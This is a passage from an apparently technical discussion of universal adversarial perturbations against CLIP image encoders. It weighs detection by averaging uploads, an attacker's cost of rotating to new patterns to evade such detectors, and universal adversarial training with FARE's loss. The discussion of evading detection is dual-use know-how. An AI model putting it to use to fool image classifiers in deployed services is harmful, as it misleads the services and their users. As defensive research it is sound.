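The defender may not need a copy of the perturbation in advance, because averaging many uploads blurs the photographs together and leaves whatever they have in common. If the fine detail in a typical photograph has a strength of 10 levels, averaging 100 attacked images reduces it to about 1 level, while a perturbation of 10 levels keeps its full strength. The perturbation could still show up if only 1% of uploads contain it. In an average of a million images, its strength would be 0.1 levels and that of the photographs' detail 0.01. Compression also leaves marks that many images share, so the defender would have to subtract an average of uploads known to be clean. A simpler alarm would be to watch for a sudden change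 in the labels, such as the service labelling most uploads "ray".

An attacker can respond to a detector for one pattern by making another, which takes 2.3 GPU-days with X-Transfer's pool of 16 at its usual setting. The detector may well miss the new pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' five patterns for GoogLeNet had cosine similarities to one another of at most 0.1. If two X-Transfer patterns were as dissimilar and had equal length, a detector for the first would score the second at about 0.1 or less. Generators such as *NAG* can also produce any number of patterns once trained.

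But frequently replacing patterns removes much of the reason for using them. By the earlier estimate, a universal pattern takes less computation than attacking each image separately only if the attacker uses it on more than about 128,000 images. If averaging exposes the pattern after a few thousand images, optimising a new one each time takes more computation per image than separate attacks would. The attacker could save some computation by slightly altering an old pattern, and could still add it to images instantly on a phone. An attacker who uploads only a few dozen images with one pattern would probably go unnoticed.

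The defender could also train the encoder on known patterns. This is much cheaper than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning because there is no need to compute a new attack for every image. It has an obvious weakness, which is that the encoder may simply learn to ignore those patterns and stay open to the next one. Shafahi and colleagues' *Universal Adversarial Training* is named after a stronger version, which keeps updating the pattern while the network trains. Applied to CLIP with FARE's measure of damage, it would be

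$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big\|f_\theta(x_b+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x_b)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The only difference from FARE is that all images share one $\delta$. A shared perturbation is easier to resist, so the encoder might lose less clean accuracy, perhaps even at the full 12/255. It would offer less protection against per-image attacks, and its value would depend on how well it resists a new universal perturbation made after training.
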